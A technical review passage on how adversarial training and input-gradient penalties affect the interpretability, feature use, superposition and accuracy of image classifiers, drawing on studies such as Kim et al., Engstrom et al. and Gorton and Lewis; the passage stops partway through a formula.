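A classifier for two-pixel images shows how robustness can change a gradient. Suppose every cat image is close to (1, 0.01) and every dog image is close to (−1, −0.01). The classifier multiplies the pixels by two weights, adds the results, and outputs "cat" if the sum is positive. The weights (1, 0) and (1, 100) both separate the classes perfectly. The gradient of the sum with respect to the input is the list of weights, so with (1, 100) a gradient map would highlight the second pixel, where cats and dogs barely differ.

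The two classifiers differ greatly in robustness. The distance from an image $x$ to the decision boundary, where the answer changes, is $|w \cdot x| / \|w\|$. For the cat image this is 1 with the weights (1, 0) and only about 0.02 with (1, 100), so an attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.05 defeats the second classifier and not the first. Dividing the distance by the length of $x$ gives the cosine of the angle between the image and the gradient (ignoring its sign):

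$$\frac{|w \cdot x|}{\|w\|\,\|x\|} = \frac{\text{distance to the boundary}}{\|x\|}$$

For a linear classifier, moving the decision boundary away from an image turns the gradient towards the image. The survey *Interpretable Deep Learning* (2021) cites a proof of this for linear classifiers with two classes. Deep networks are not linear, so the proof does not cover them.

Kim and colleagues propose that adversarial training of deep networks keeps gradients close to the image manifold, the small set of natural-looking images among all possible combinations of pixel values. To test this, they trained a second network to compress natural images into short codes and rebuild them. Because such a network rebuilds unnatural images badly, they used the distance between an image and its reconstruction to estimate how far the image lies from the manifold. They then attacked classifiers of handwritten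 digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs. On all three datasets, the attacked images lay closer to the manifold when the classifier had been adversarially trained, and closer still when the training used stronger attacks.

Kim and colleagues' explanation resembles the two-pixel example. Ordinary training can leave the decision boundary tilted along directions in which the data hardly vary, because a tilt there causes no errors on the training data. The gradient is perpendicular to the boundary, so the tilt makes it point away from natural images. A tilted boundary also passes close to the data, so small attacks can push examples across it. Adversarial training therefore reduces the tilt. Kim and colleagues saw this happen with two clouds of points in a plane, where training against a stronger attack removed more of the tilt. They offer the explanation only as a conjecture for real images.

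Making networks more interpretable also seems to make them more robust. Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, found that training networks to have interpretable gradients improved their robustness.

### Gradient scores against attack strength

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the better-looking gradients were better explanations. They used the method described earlier on CIFAR-10, training a new network on images with some pixels blanked out. Testing the original network on these images would be misleading, because its accuracy could fall just because the images were unfamiliar. One version of the test, remove and retrain, blanks the top-ranked pixels, and the other, keep and retrain, blanks the bottom-ranked ones.

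Kim and colleagues ran both versions on classifiers trained with $\ell_2$ budgets from 0 to 1.6 in steps of 0.08. Their pixel values ranged from −1 to 1, so the largest budget corresponds to 0.8 on the 0-to-1 scale used so far.

The scores rose with the strength of the training attack, except for the plain gradient of $\ell_2$-trained networks under keep and retrain. Apart from this exception, networks with higher gradient scores were almost always less accurate on the test set, so over this range accuracy began to fall as soon as the gradients improved. The classifier was small and had only 73.6 per cent accuracy before any adversarial training, compared with more than 92 per cent for the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks in the previous section. A stronger network could have a different trade-off curve.

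One of Kim and colleagues' two proposals for easing the trade-off is to combine adversarial training with a better attribution map. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel values gave higher scores than the gradient alone, and they suggest trying more elaborate methods such as Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Changing the map doesn't affect the network's accuracy, and with a better map, a weaker training attack might be enough to reach the same score.

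The other proposal is to find better ways of training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. At a given accuracy, $\ell_\infty$ training was much better than $\ell_2$ training at identifying unimportant pixels and only slightly worse at identifying important ones.

These scores are better evidence than a map's appearance, but they do not establish that the map is faithful, meaning that it correctly shows what the network uses. Training a fresh network tests only whether the highlighted pixels carry information about the class. Suppose a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, but a map wrongly highlights the hull. Blanking the hull would still make boats harder for a fresh network to learn, so the map would score well.

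Scores from different classifiers are also hard to compare. If an ordinary network combines thousands of weak cues, as in the invented task of Tsipras and colleagues, a correct map of it may score poorly because many cues remain after the top-ranked pixels are removed. A robust network that depends on a few strong cues would score higher even if both maps were equally faithful. Kim and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes the gradient better reflect the network's internal representation. Their results more directly support the weaker claim that the highlighted pixels matter more for the task.

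### From texture to shape

A more direct way to learn what a network uses is to destroy one kind of information and see whether its predictions change. Ordinary classifiers depend heavily on texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) gives the example of an image with a cat's shape and an elephant's skin texture. People go by the shape, but a standard network labelled it an Indian elephant with 64 per cent confidence.

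Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether adversarial training changes this preference. They altered test images in three ways. Stylising repaints a photograph in the style of a random painting, which destroys most of its texture but keeps the overall shapes. Saturating pushes every pixel value towards 0 or 1, which removes texture but keeps outlines. Shuffling cuts the image into square pieces and rearranges them, which destroys shapes but keeps texture. None of the networks had been trained on images altered in these ways.

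The table gives their results on Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 257 categories. Apart from clean accuracy, each figure is the percentage of a network's correctly classified images that it still classified correctly after the change. The underfitted network, included as a control, is an ordinary one whose accuracy is as low as the robust networks'.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Stylised | Strongly saturated | 4 pieces shuffled | 16 pieces shuffled |
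|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.32 | 16.83 | 20.03 | 84.76 | 51.50 |
| Underfitted | 69.04 | 9.75 | 23.08 | 75.59 | 33.41 |
| $\ell_\infty$, 1/255 | 79.11 | 22.07 | 34.80 | 78.11 | 35.03 |
| $\ell_\infty$, 2/255 | 76.51 | 21.89 | 37.83 | 74.25 | 30.77 |
| $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 72.22 | 21.10 | 45.45 | 68.54 | 26.45 |
| $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 66.41 | 19.75 | 51.91 | 58.13 | 20.14 |

The robust networks did better on images with the texture removed and worse on images with the shape removed. Lower accuracy alone does not explain their gains on stylised and saturated images, because the underfitted control network did far worse than they did on both. Lower accuracy does explain more of the shuffling results. When images were shuffled in 16 pieces, the underfitted network did about as badly as the network trained with a budget of 1/255, so only the further fall at larger budgets is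 clear evidence that the robust networks rely on shape.

How much constraint is worthwhile depends on how the test images are altered. On stylised images, the smallest budget produced the whole gain and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points, while larger budgets slightly reduced the gain. The network trained at 8/255 classified only about 13 per cent of all test images correctly both before and after stylising, compared with 14 per cent for the ordinary network and 17 per cent for the one trained at 1/255. On saturated images, larger budgets kept increasing the gain, but by less for each point of clean accuracy lost. The first 4.2 points lost came with a rise of 14.8 points, and the next 12.7 with a further 17.1.

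In slides for a talk, Zhang and Zhu suggest that the shift happens because attacks mostly alter small local details. Adversarial training would then work like adding images with corrupted details to the training data, making the network depend less on those details. If so, other kinds of corruption should have a similar effect. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found that training on images with distorted colours, noise and blur also substantially reduces texture bias.

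Training on stylised images has a larger effect but can also reduce accuracy. In figures that Zhang and Zhu reproduce from the work on elephant skin, a network trained only on stylised images classified images by shape rather than texture 81 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for an ordinary network. Its accuracy on normal ImageNet photographs was 60.2 per cent, compared with 76.1 per cent for the ordinary network.

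A network that relies more on shape makes errors that are more familiar to people, but its parts may still be hard to interpret. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) found that most hidden neurons in robust networks detected simple low-level features, rather than shapes as expected, and favoured neither shape nor texture strongly.

### What robust representations contain

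Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, looked at a network's representation of an image, by which they mean the activations of the layer just before the output. They took two images, such as a dog and a bird, and altered the dog picture step by step until its representation was as close as possible to that of the bird:

$$\min_\delta \; \|R(x_{\text{dog}} + \delta) - R(x_{\text{bird}})\|_2$$

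When an image of a dog was altered so that an ordinary network represented it almost the same way as an image of a bird, it still looked like the dog. With a robust network, the altered image looked like the bird. This also worked for images of classes that were absent from the training data, so the robust network's representation held more information than its original task required.

Robustness to small changes could explain part of this result, since a robust network's representation should not move far when the image barely changes. But the researchers could not match the target's representation closely until they allowed changes much larger than those used in training. Training on small attacks had therefore also affected how the network responded to much larger changes.

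One way to test what a single component of the representation detects is to alter an image to make that component as large as possible. This produced mostly meaningless patterns for ordinary networks, but recognisable features such as stripes or red limbs for robust ones. In robust networks, the same component produced the same feature from different starting images, and the test photographs that activated it most strongly also showed that feature.

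Researchers can get clearer pictures from ordinary networks by adding rules that favour natural-looking images, but then it is hard to tell whether a pattern comes from the network or the rules. Engstrom and colleagues needed no such rules for robust networks, so their pictures are better evidence about the network. But the evidence is still largely visual, and they did not ask independent viewers to name the features. Boychev (2023), a secondary-school student, added numerical comparisons in a small follow-up, *Interpretable Computer Vision Models through Adversarial Training*, and also found the robust network's features closer to those of real images. The robust network's accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images was 85 per cent, compared with 92.7 per cent for the ordinary network.

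Engstrom and colleagues explain these results by arguing that adversarial training forces the network to ignore the attacker's tiny changes to pixels, which people also ignore. The network therefore has to use features more like those that people use.

### Plausible and faithful counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation is an altered input that the network assigns to a different class, such as a handwritten 3 changed until the network classifies it as an 8. It is plausible if it looks like a real 8, and faithful if it matches what the network has learned about 8s. Plausibility and faithfulness can conflict, because a method designed to generate realistic digits may produce a convincing 8 for any network, even one that has learned something quite different about 8s.

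In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Are Neural Networks Robust to Gradient-Based Adversaries Also More Explainable?*, Senthilkumar (2024) searched for faithful counterfactuals and then measured how plausible they were. The search changed an input to reach the target class, with one penalty for moving too far from the original and another for being untypical of the class as the network has learned it. Senthilkumar measured implausibility as the average distance from the resulting counterfactual to its 100 nearest real examples of the target class.

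The thesis used MNIST digits and California Housing, a table with eight columns of housing data. For each dataset, Senthilkumar trained one ordinary network and three robust ones, all with a single hidden layer. Some searches stopped at the decision boundary, where the network's prediction changes. Others continued towards the inputs most typical of the new class, according to the network. In the table below, lower implausibility is better. Values can't be compared between the two datasets because they use different distance measures.

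| $\ell_\infty$ training budget | MNIST clean accuracy (%) | Implausibility at boundary | Implausibility inside class | Housing clean accuracy (%) | Implausibility at boundary | Implausibility inside class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1 | 0.437 | 0.390 | 85.7 | 1.673 | 2.358 |
| 0.05 | 98.3 | 0.416 | 0.262 | 84.0 | 1.390 | 2.632 |
| 0.1 | 98.4 | 0.411 | 0.236 | 81.0 | 1.224 | 2.884 |
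| 0.3 | 96.9 | 0.412 | 0.221 | 77.1 | 1.196 | 2.762 |

On MNIST, a budget of 0.1 reduced implausibility inside the class by 39 per cent without lowering clean accuracy. Raising the budget to 0.3 lowered accuracy by 1.5 points and reduced implausibility only slightly further. MNIST is an easy task, though, and Tsipras and colleagues also found that a budget of 0.1 did not reduce accuracy on it.

The housing networks' counterfactuals improved less, and their accuracy fell more. At the boundary, the counterfactuals' implausibility fell by up to 29 per cent, but the network with that improvement lost 8.6 points of accuracy. Inside the class, every robust network produced less plausible counterfactuals than the ordinary one.

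The thesis does not score faithfulness separately, so its results depend on the search penalty working equally well for every network. If it did, the housing results show that robustness can make the inputs a network treats as most typical of a class less realistic. Senthilkumar suggests that adversarial training moved these inputs away from the real data to accommodate the attacked examples. Engstrom and colleagues' explanation also gives a reason to expect weaker results on tables. A small change to every pixel leaves a digit readable, but a small change to a number in a table can alter its meaning, so a network that ignores such changes is not necessarily using the data as a person would.

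## Why robust networks represent fewer features

Adversarially trained classifiers are less accurate than ordinary ones and, by several measures, easier to interpret. Both effects could arise because adversarial training makes the network represent fewer features, with less overlap between them. Overlapping features, known as superposition, let a network use more information about each input, but they also let an attacker change one feature by slightly changing many others. A network with fewer, less overlapping features would be less accurate because it represents less of each input, and easier to interpret because each neuron responds to fewer unrelated things.

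### Five features in two dimensions

A simplified version of the toy network that stored five features as a pentagon illustrates the trade-off. Let $x_1$ to $x_5$ be the strengths of the five features, and give each feature a direction $w_i$ of length 1, with neighbouring directions 72 degrees apart. The network multiplies each direction by its feature's strength and adds the results to get a point $h$ in two dimensions. It reads feature 1 back by measuring how far $h$ extends along $w_1$:

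$$w_1 \cdot h = x_1 + 0.31\,x_2 - 0.81\,x_3 - 0.81\,x_4 + 0.31\,x_5$$

Each coefficient is the cosine of the angle between that feature's direction and $w_1$. Without overlap, the readout would be $x_1$ alone.

Suppose an attacker can change the five strengths by a total $\ell_2$ size of $\epsilon$. The readout moves furthest if the attacker divides the budget in proportion to the coefficients. It then moves by

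$$\epsilon\sqrt{1 + 2\cos^2 72^\circ + 2\cos^2 144^\circ} = \epsilon\sqrt{5/2} \approx 1.58\,\epsilon$$

With a budget of 0.1, the attacker raises feature 1 by 0.063, raises its two neighbours by 0.020 each and lowers the other two by 0.051 each. This moves the readout by 0.158, of which only 0.063 comes from feature 1. The rest comes from the other four features, which should have no effect on the readout.

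If the network keeps only two features, at right angles, an attacker with a budget of 0.1 can move either readout by at most 0.1. Removing the weakness this way means dropping three of the five features, so the network will do worse on any task that needs them. A network with five dimensions could keep all five features at right angles, so the trade-off in this example depends on the number of dimensions being fixed. More generally, if $n$ directions of length 1 are spread evenly over $m$ dimensions, the attacker's advantage is $\sqrt{n/m}$.

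The example leaves out the filtering that real networks do. Many apply a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero, and they can subtract a small amount first so that weak positive interference also becomes zero. This works on ordinary inputs, where few features are active together. An attacker can still activate many overlapping features at once, so that their combined interference is too large to filter out.

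### Superposition and vulnerability in toy models

Elhage and colleagues tested how superposition affects adversarial vulnerability in small networks that compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. They increased superposition by making the features rarer. Attacks could change an input by up to a tenth of the average input's $\ell_2$ norm. As superposition formed, vulnerability rose more than threefold, closely following the number of features per dimension.

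More data might not fix this weakness, because overlap can remain the best way to represent rare features even with unlimited data. Elhage and colleagues also noted that their idea predicts robust networks will perform worse and be easier to interpret, but they hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to real adversarial examples. Adversarial training reduced superposition in their experiments, but eliminating it took attacks as large as 80 per cent of the input's size. Gao and colleagues later tried a more direct remedy, setting most weights to zero.

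In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested whether superposition affects adversarial vulnerability and vice versa. Their toy networks had 100 features and 20 dimensions. They first varied superposition by training 30 networks on data in which each feature was present between 10 and 100 per cent of the time. Vulnerability mostly rose with features per dimension, but it dipped where the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.

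For data of the same sparsity, adversarial training on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs lowered the number of features per dimension in the same kinds of network. In the pair of networks examined closely, the average overlap between features was about twice as large in the ordinary network as in the robust one. Some robust networks also resisted attack better than their features per dimension would suggest, so the arrangement of features probably matters as well as their number.

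Changing how often features appear also changes the inputs the networks are tested on. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2025) instead varied the number of dimensions and classes. The network received several pieces of evidence for each class and had to output the class with the most total evidence. An attack counted as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct one.

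When the network had as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed at every budget tested. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and their directions closely matched those calculated from the overlaps, with an average cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97 (1 is a perfect match). The researchers also kept one class's direction at right angles to all the others, and attacks between the remaining classes then did not alter that class's inputs. Superposition is therefore enough to make a network vulnerable, though Stevinson and colleagues do not claim that it is the only cause.

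### Evidence from image classifiers

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real image classifier, so researchers have to estimate superposition indirectly. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet with $\ell_2$ budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. They limited each autoencoder to 8, 16 or 32 active features at a time and measured how well it reconstructed the network's activations. At each limit, the reconstruction error was lower for more robust networks. They interpret this as less superposition, since an autoencoder with few active features should reconstruct activations less accurately when many features overlap.

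This is weaker evidence than the toy models provide. Gorton and Lewis could think of no other cause for the lower error, but a robust network's activations may vary in fewer independent directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct even if the features overlapped just as much. The experiment also tests only the effect of robustness on superposition, not the reverse, because Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition in a real network.

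In the network's last block, an ordinary image activated 126 autoencoder features on average, while an image attacked with projected gradient descent activated 351. The weaker fast gradient sign method raised the average only to 128.

Stevinson and colleagues changed superposition in part of a real network by inserting a narrow layer just before the output of vision transformers, another type of image classifier. In one example, an attack that made a truck look like a car to the network also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". The overlaps between the classes' directions in the narrow layer predicted such side effects. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 with a two-dimensional layer and 0.16 with a ten-dimensional one. These correlations concern an attack's side effects rather than its chance of success, so they do not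 establish how much of a classifier's vulnerability comes from superposition.

Even weight decay, a common form of regularisation that penalises large weights, can increase the overlap. When Stevinson and colleagues removed the narrow layer and trained the transformer with increasing weight decay, the number of dimensions the network effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Regularisation can therefore make a network simpler in one sense while making its features more entangled.

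### Networks that gain features

If superposition is the main cause of vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce it everywhere. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that it does not. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer and calculated each feature's share $p_i$ of the total activation over many inputs. They then computed the number of effective features:

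$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Four features with equal shares give $F = 4$. If one feature has 70 per cent of the activation and the other three have 10 per cent each, $F$ is about 2.6, because the less used features count for less. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons in the layer gives the measure of superposition, and a value above 1 means the features must overlap. In toy networks, where the researchers could also calculate superposition from the weights, the two measures had a correlation of 0.94.

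Bereska and colleagues applied the measure to networks trained on handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-10. The effect of adversarial training depended on how hard the task was and how large the network was:

- **Difficulty.** When networks had to separate only two classes, the number of effective features rose to as much as double. With ten classes it fell by up to 60 per cent, most of all in early layers. The clothing pictures, which are harder to classify than digits, led to larger reductions.
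- **Size.** Networks with a single hidden layer of 8 neurons lost features on every digit task. Those with 512 neurons gained features even with all ten digits.
- **Depth.** In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the deepest layers gained up to four times as many. At a quarter of the normal width, the gain in the deepest layers disappeared.

Bereska and colleagues distinguish scarcity, in which a small network with a difficult task has to discard features to become robust, from abundance, in which a large network with an easy task can add features that help it resist attack. The pattern has exceptions. With three classes, for example, mild adversarial training often added features and stronger training removed them. The researchers could not explain this result.

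The results appear to contradict those of Gorton and Lewis, who studied the same basic design, ResNet-18, and found signs of less superposition after adversarial training. The difference in tasks may explain some of this, because ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes as CIFAR-10, so a ResNet-18 is more likely to run short of capacity on it. The studies also used different measures, one reconstruction error and the other a count of effective features. No one has yet applied both measures to the same networks.

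The number of effective features can also rise without more overlap. A layer of 512 neurons could go from 100 effective features to 200 and still have room for all of them at right angles. That would fit the capacity account, because the layer would not need superposition. But the account cannot easily explain a layer that becomes more robust while its effective features increasingly outnumber its neurons.

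The feature counts depend on the quality of the autoencoder, and Bereska and colleagues recommend using them to compare networks rather than as literal totals. Their main statistical analysis also combines counts from clean and attacked images. Attacks can activate extra features, so some of the measured increase might come from the attacked images rather than the network's training.

### Which features adversarial training removes

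The capacity account predicts that a network short of space will drop features, but not which ones. A likely answer comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They use "feature" more broadly, for any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. For a task with labels $y$ of +1 or −1, they define two quantities:

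$$\text{usefulness} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,f(x)\,\big] \qquad \text{robust usefulness} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]$$

A feature's agreement with the label can be measured on clean data or under attack. The clean measure is positive if the feature tends to agree with the label. The measure under attack is the same agreement after an attacker has reduced it as much as the perturbation budget allows. A non-robust feature is useful on clean data but, on average, points to the wrong label under attack.

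Tsipras and colleagues invented a task that contains both kinds of feature. The average of its 10,000 weak features has a usefulness of about 0.95, which the attack changes to −0.95. The strong feature starts slightly lower, at 0.90, but falls only to 0.84 under attack. Ordinary training uses both because both lower the loss, whereas adversarial training penalises reliance on the average of the weak features.

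Ilyas and colleagues argued that real photographs also contain non-robust features, and tested this by building two altered versions of the CIFAR-10 training set. For the first, they matched representations as Engstrom and colleagues did. They took a training image, such as a dog, and changed an unrelated image until an adversarially trained network represented the two almost identically. They gave the changed image the dog's label, but it contained mainly the features of the dog that the robust network used. A new network trained on such images in the ordinary way was accurate on the original test set and also fairly robust, so removing features from the data had produced robustness without adversarial training of the new network.

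The second set consisted of images that looked mislabelled. For example, the researchers altered a dog picture slightly so that an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat", although a person would still see a dog. A new network trained only on such images achieved good accuracy on unaltered, correctly labelled test images. The tiny changes must therefore have carried real information about the classes.

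Non-robust features may not explain all adversarial vulnerability, as *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* acknowledges. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls attacks that don't directly use non-robust features "adversarial bugs", and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights. Removing a blind spot need not remove anything useful from the network. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features respond to small patterns tied to robust features, and may be more interpretable than they look. A network that drops these features could lose something meaningful to people.

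Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connected non-robust features to superposition using the same kind of toy network as Gorton and Lewis. He made 30 of the 100 features strong by multiplying their values by 6, and made the other 70 weak by multiplying theirs by 0.2. The weak features served as the non-robust ones. Adversarial training removed exactly those 70 at all four sparsity levels he tested, while ordinary training removed none at the two highest levels. On this explanation, adversarial training drops the features that an attacker can easily corrupt, and superposition falls because the network has fewer features to store.

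The design makes this result very likely, however. The attack budget was a tenth of the average input's size, or at least 0.9, while a weak feature's value never exceeded 0.2, so the attacker could overwhelm any weak feature. Dropping a weak feature also added little to the network's loss. The loss was squared error, so an active weak feature mattered only about 1/900 as much as an active strong one. In the theory of Ilyas and colleagues, by contrast, non-robust features can be as useful as robust ones, and accuracy falls because the network loses them. Elimadi's experiment supports the link between robustness and dropped features, but it can't explain how much accuracy a real classifier loses when it drops them.

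### The cost in larger networks

Gorton and Lewis conclude that, if superposition is a primary cause of adversarial examples, the trade-off is fundamental and unavoidable. Superposition lets a network work like a much larger one, and a robust network must lose that advantage. The five-feature example suggests that the trade-off is unavoidable only while the number of dimensions stays fixed.

In the vision transformers of Stevinson and colleagues, widening the narrow layer from two dimensions to ten reduced the average overlap between classes from 0.61 to 0.12, and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 58.7 to 89.3 per cent. There was no trade-off because the network had more room to separate the same ten classes.

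Whether extra width can also reduce the accuracy lost to adversarial training depends on why a feature is fragile. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the fragility to the data. If a useful pattern is so faint that an attacker can erase or reverse it within the budget, no network can use it safely, however large. Tsipras and colleagues proved a limit of this kind. Stevinson and colleagues instead argue that the same feature can be robust or fragile depending on how the network encodes it. A wider network could then keep the feature and make it robust by moving it away from the others.

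The experiment with mislabelled images seems to favour the first view, because the information survived the move to a new network. But it could also have survived because networks trained on similar data may arrange their features similarly. In the toy models of Stevinson and colleagues, 98 per cent of attacks transferred to another network when correlations in the data forced both networks to use nearly the same arrangement, compared with 5 per cent when the features were uncorrelated. Gorton and Lewis therefore suggest that the mislabelled images taught the new network real features through the overlaps between features. A photograph classifier could have both kinds of fragility, and no one has measured how much each contributes.

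Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network may need enough spare capacity to become robust without losing ability. Bunzel's figures are consistent with this but do not isolate the effect of network size. Neither Bereska and colleagues nor Gorton and Lewis report the clean accuracy of the networks whose features they studied, so the idea that representing fewer features lowers accuracy remains untested in real classifiers.

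Extra width also helps the ordinary network used as the matched baseline. That network can use the new dimensions to represent still more overlapping features, and its accuracy may rise as fast as the robust network's. If the capacity account is right, the accuracy gap closes only when the ordinary network has no more useful features to add. This may happen at a small width on an easy task such as handwritten digits, and at a much larger width on ImageNet.

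The capacity account's other claim, that having fewer features makes a network easier to interpret, is also uncertain. If this were the whole explanation, networks that gain features under adversarial training should not become easier to interpret. Bereska and colleagues suggest that these networks may replace shortcuts that people cannot interpret with a larger number of features that people can. Alternatively, only networks that lose features may become easier to interpret. Testing which is right would require a separate measure of interpretability, such as asking people to name the features in networks that gained features and in networks that lost them.

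## Penalising input gradients, and what happens when the penalty is too strong

Adversarial training makes gradient maps clearer only as a side effect. A more direct method adds the size of the input gradient to the loss, which trains the network to change its output little when the input changes slightly. A single number sets the strength of this penalty, so the method is a good case for working out why a strong penalty ruins a network while a weak one can barely reduce its accuracy.

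### Differentiating twice

Drucker and Le Cun introduced the penalty in 1992 and found that it could improve accuracy on new data. Ross and Doshi-Velez revived it to make networks more robust and easier to interpret. Their training minimises

$$\sum_n \Big[ L(\theta, x_n, y_n) + \lambda \, \big\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x_n, y_n)\big\|_2^2 \Big]$$

where $\nabla_x L$ is the input gradient and the penalty is the sum of its squared values.

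At each step, the training algorithm computes the loss and works backwards through the network to find the derivative of the loss with respect to every pixel. The penalty depends on the weights through these derivatives, so the algorithm must then differentiate again with respect to the weights. This is called double backpropagation. It slightly more than doubled the time per batch of images in Ross and Doshi-Velez's experiments, while adversarial training nearly tripled it. Strongly penalised networks also took longer to reach high accuracy.

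Penalising input gradients resembles adversarial training against a very small attack. A small change $\delta$ to the input raises the loss by about $\nabla_x L \cdot \delta$. If the change can have an $\ell_2$ norm of at most $\epsilon$, the worst attack moves along the gradient and raises the loss by about $\epsilon\|\nabla_x L\|_2$. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit of $\epsilon$, the worst attack moves every pixel value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. The increase is then about $\epsilon\|\nabla_x L\|_1$, where the $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Shrinking the gradient therefore limits the damage without the need to compute any attack. The approximation gets worse for larger changes.

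A network can have a small loss gradient and still be sensitive to its input. Suppose a classifier with one weight $w$ gives the correct class a probability of $1/(1+e^{-wx})$. The size of its loss gradient is $w$ times the probability of the wrong class. At $x = 1$, raising $w$ from 2 to 10 shrinks the gradient from 0.24 to 0.0005, because the classifier becomes almost certain. At $x = 0.1$, close to the decision boundary, the same change triples the gradient from 0.9 to 2.7. The penalty therefore relies on training examples near the boundary, where high confidence does not mask the network's sensitivity. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) warns that several earlier defences based on small gradients had a problem of this kind, known as gradient obfuscation.

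### Digits, letters and a small test with people

Ross and Doshi-Velez trained small image classifiers on MNIST digits, SVHN house numbers and notMNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces. They do not tabulate clean accuracy, but say it usually did not differ significantly from normal.

They tested robustness mainly with the fast gradient sign method. Against attacks designed for other networks, the penalised networks were the most accurate at large budgets, though adversarially trained networks sometimes did slightly better at budgets up to 0.3, the budget they were trained with. The penalised networks seemed vulnerable to attacks designed for them, but those attacks fooled every other network equally well, possibly because they had changed what the images actually showed.

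The experiment with 11 subjects tested this idea. The researchers altered images of digits and house numbers until a network gave a wrong answer they had chosen, then asked each subject for the two most plausible labels. Each subject saw 30 images, ten altered to fool each of three kinds of network. One kind was trained by distillation, an older defence in which a network learns to copy an earlier network's probabilities. In the table, a mistake counts as reasonable if the subject named the network's wrong answer as plausible or found the image unrecognisable.

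| Share of images (%) | Ordinary network | Distilled network | Network with gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: people fooled | 2.0 | 0.0 | 16.4 |
| Digits: mistake reasonable | 26.0 | 23.5 | 41.8 |
| House numbers: people fooled | 40.0 | 1.7 | 46.3 |
| House numbers: mistake reasonable | 63.3 | 25.4 | 81.5 |

People found the penalised networks' mistakes the most reasonable on both datasets. But chance could explain the difference from ordinary networks in unreasonable mistakes on either dataset (p = 0.07 and 0.08). The study also left out adversarially trained networks, so it cannot show that a direct penalty does better than adversarial training.

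The evidence on gradient maps is visual. When Ross and Doshi-Velez varied the penalty strength $\lambda$ on the house-number images, the maps tended to look clearer at the values where the network resisted attack better.

### The penalty on ImageNet

For several years, researchers regarded gradient penalties as much weaker than adversarial training on large datasets. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, challenged this view using a Swin transformer, an image classifier. They penalised the $\ell_1$ size of the gradient, which matches an $\ell_\infty$ attack, and tested the network with AutoAttack. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

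| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust at 1/255 | Robust at 2/255 | Robust at 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 | 1.85 |
| Adversarial training at 4/255 | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 | 2.94 |

The penalty lowered clean accuracy by 6.4 points, almost as much as adversarial training did (7.0 points), but each batch took only 63 per cent as long. Judged by eye, the gradients of both robust networks resembled the input images and followed the edges of objects. The comparison covers only one penalty strength, so it is unclear whether a weaker penalty would have produced similar gradients with less loss of accuracy.

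How well the penalty works can depend on the network's activation function. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 that uses ReLU with a copy that uses GELU, a similar function without ReLU's sharp corner at zero. The penalty gave the GELU network almost the same clean and robust accuracy as adversarial training did. With the same penalty, the ReLU network's clean accuracy fell sharply and its robust accuracy barely rose. The input gradient of a ReLU network jumps wherever a neuron switches on or off, and the derivatives used in training contain no information about how to move those jumps.

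Double backpropagation is another obstacle at this scale. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* avoids it by using finite differences, which estimate a gradient from the change in loss between two nearby inputs. Training robust ImageNet networks this way took 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards.

### Training towards a chosen map

Penalising the whole gradient discourages useful sensitivity as well as useless sensitivity. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) describes a penalty that applies only to inputs a person has marked as irrelevant, such as the background of a photograph. *Spatial Information Bottleneck for Interpretable Visual Recognition* (2025) describes a similar method that penalises sensitivity to the background and rewards dependence on the foreground. This method still requires differentiating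 twice, which accounts for most of the extra computation during training.

Noack and colleagues specified a complete target map $I(x)$ for every training image. With $J(x)$ standing for the gradient of the correct class's score, they minimised

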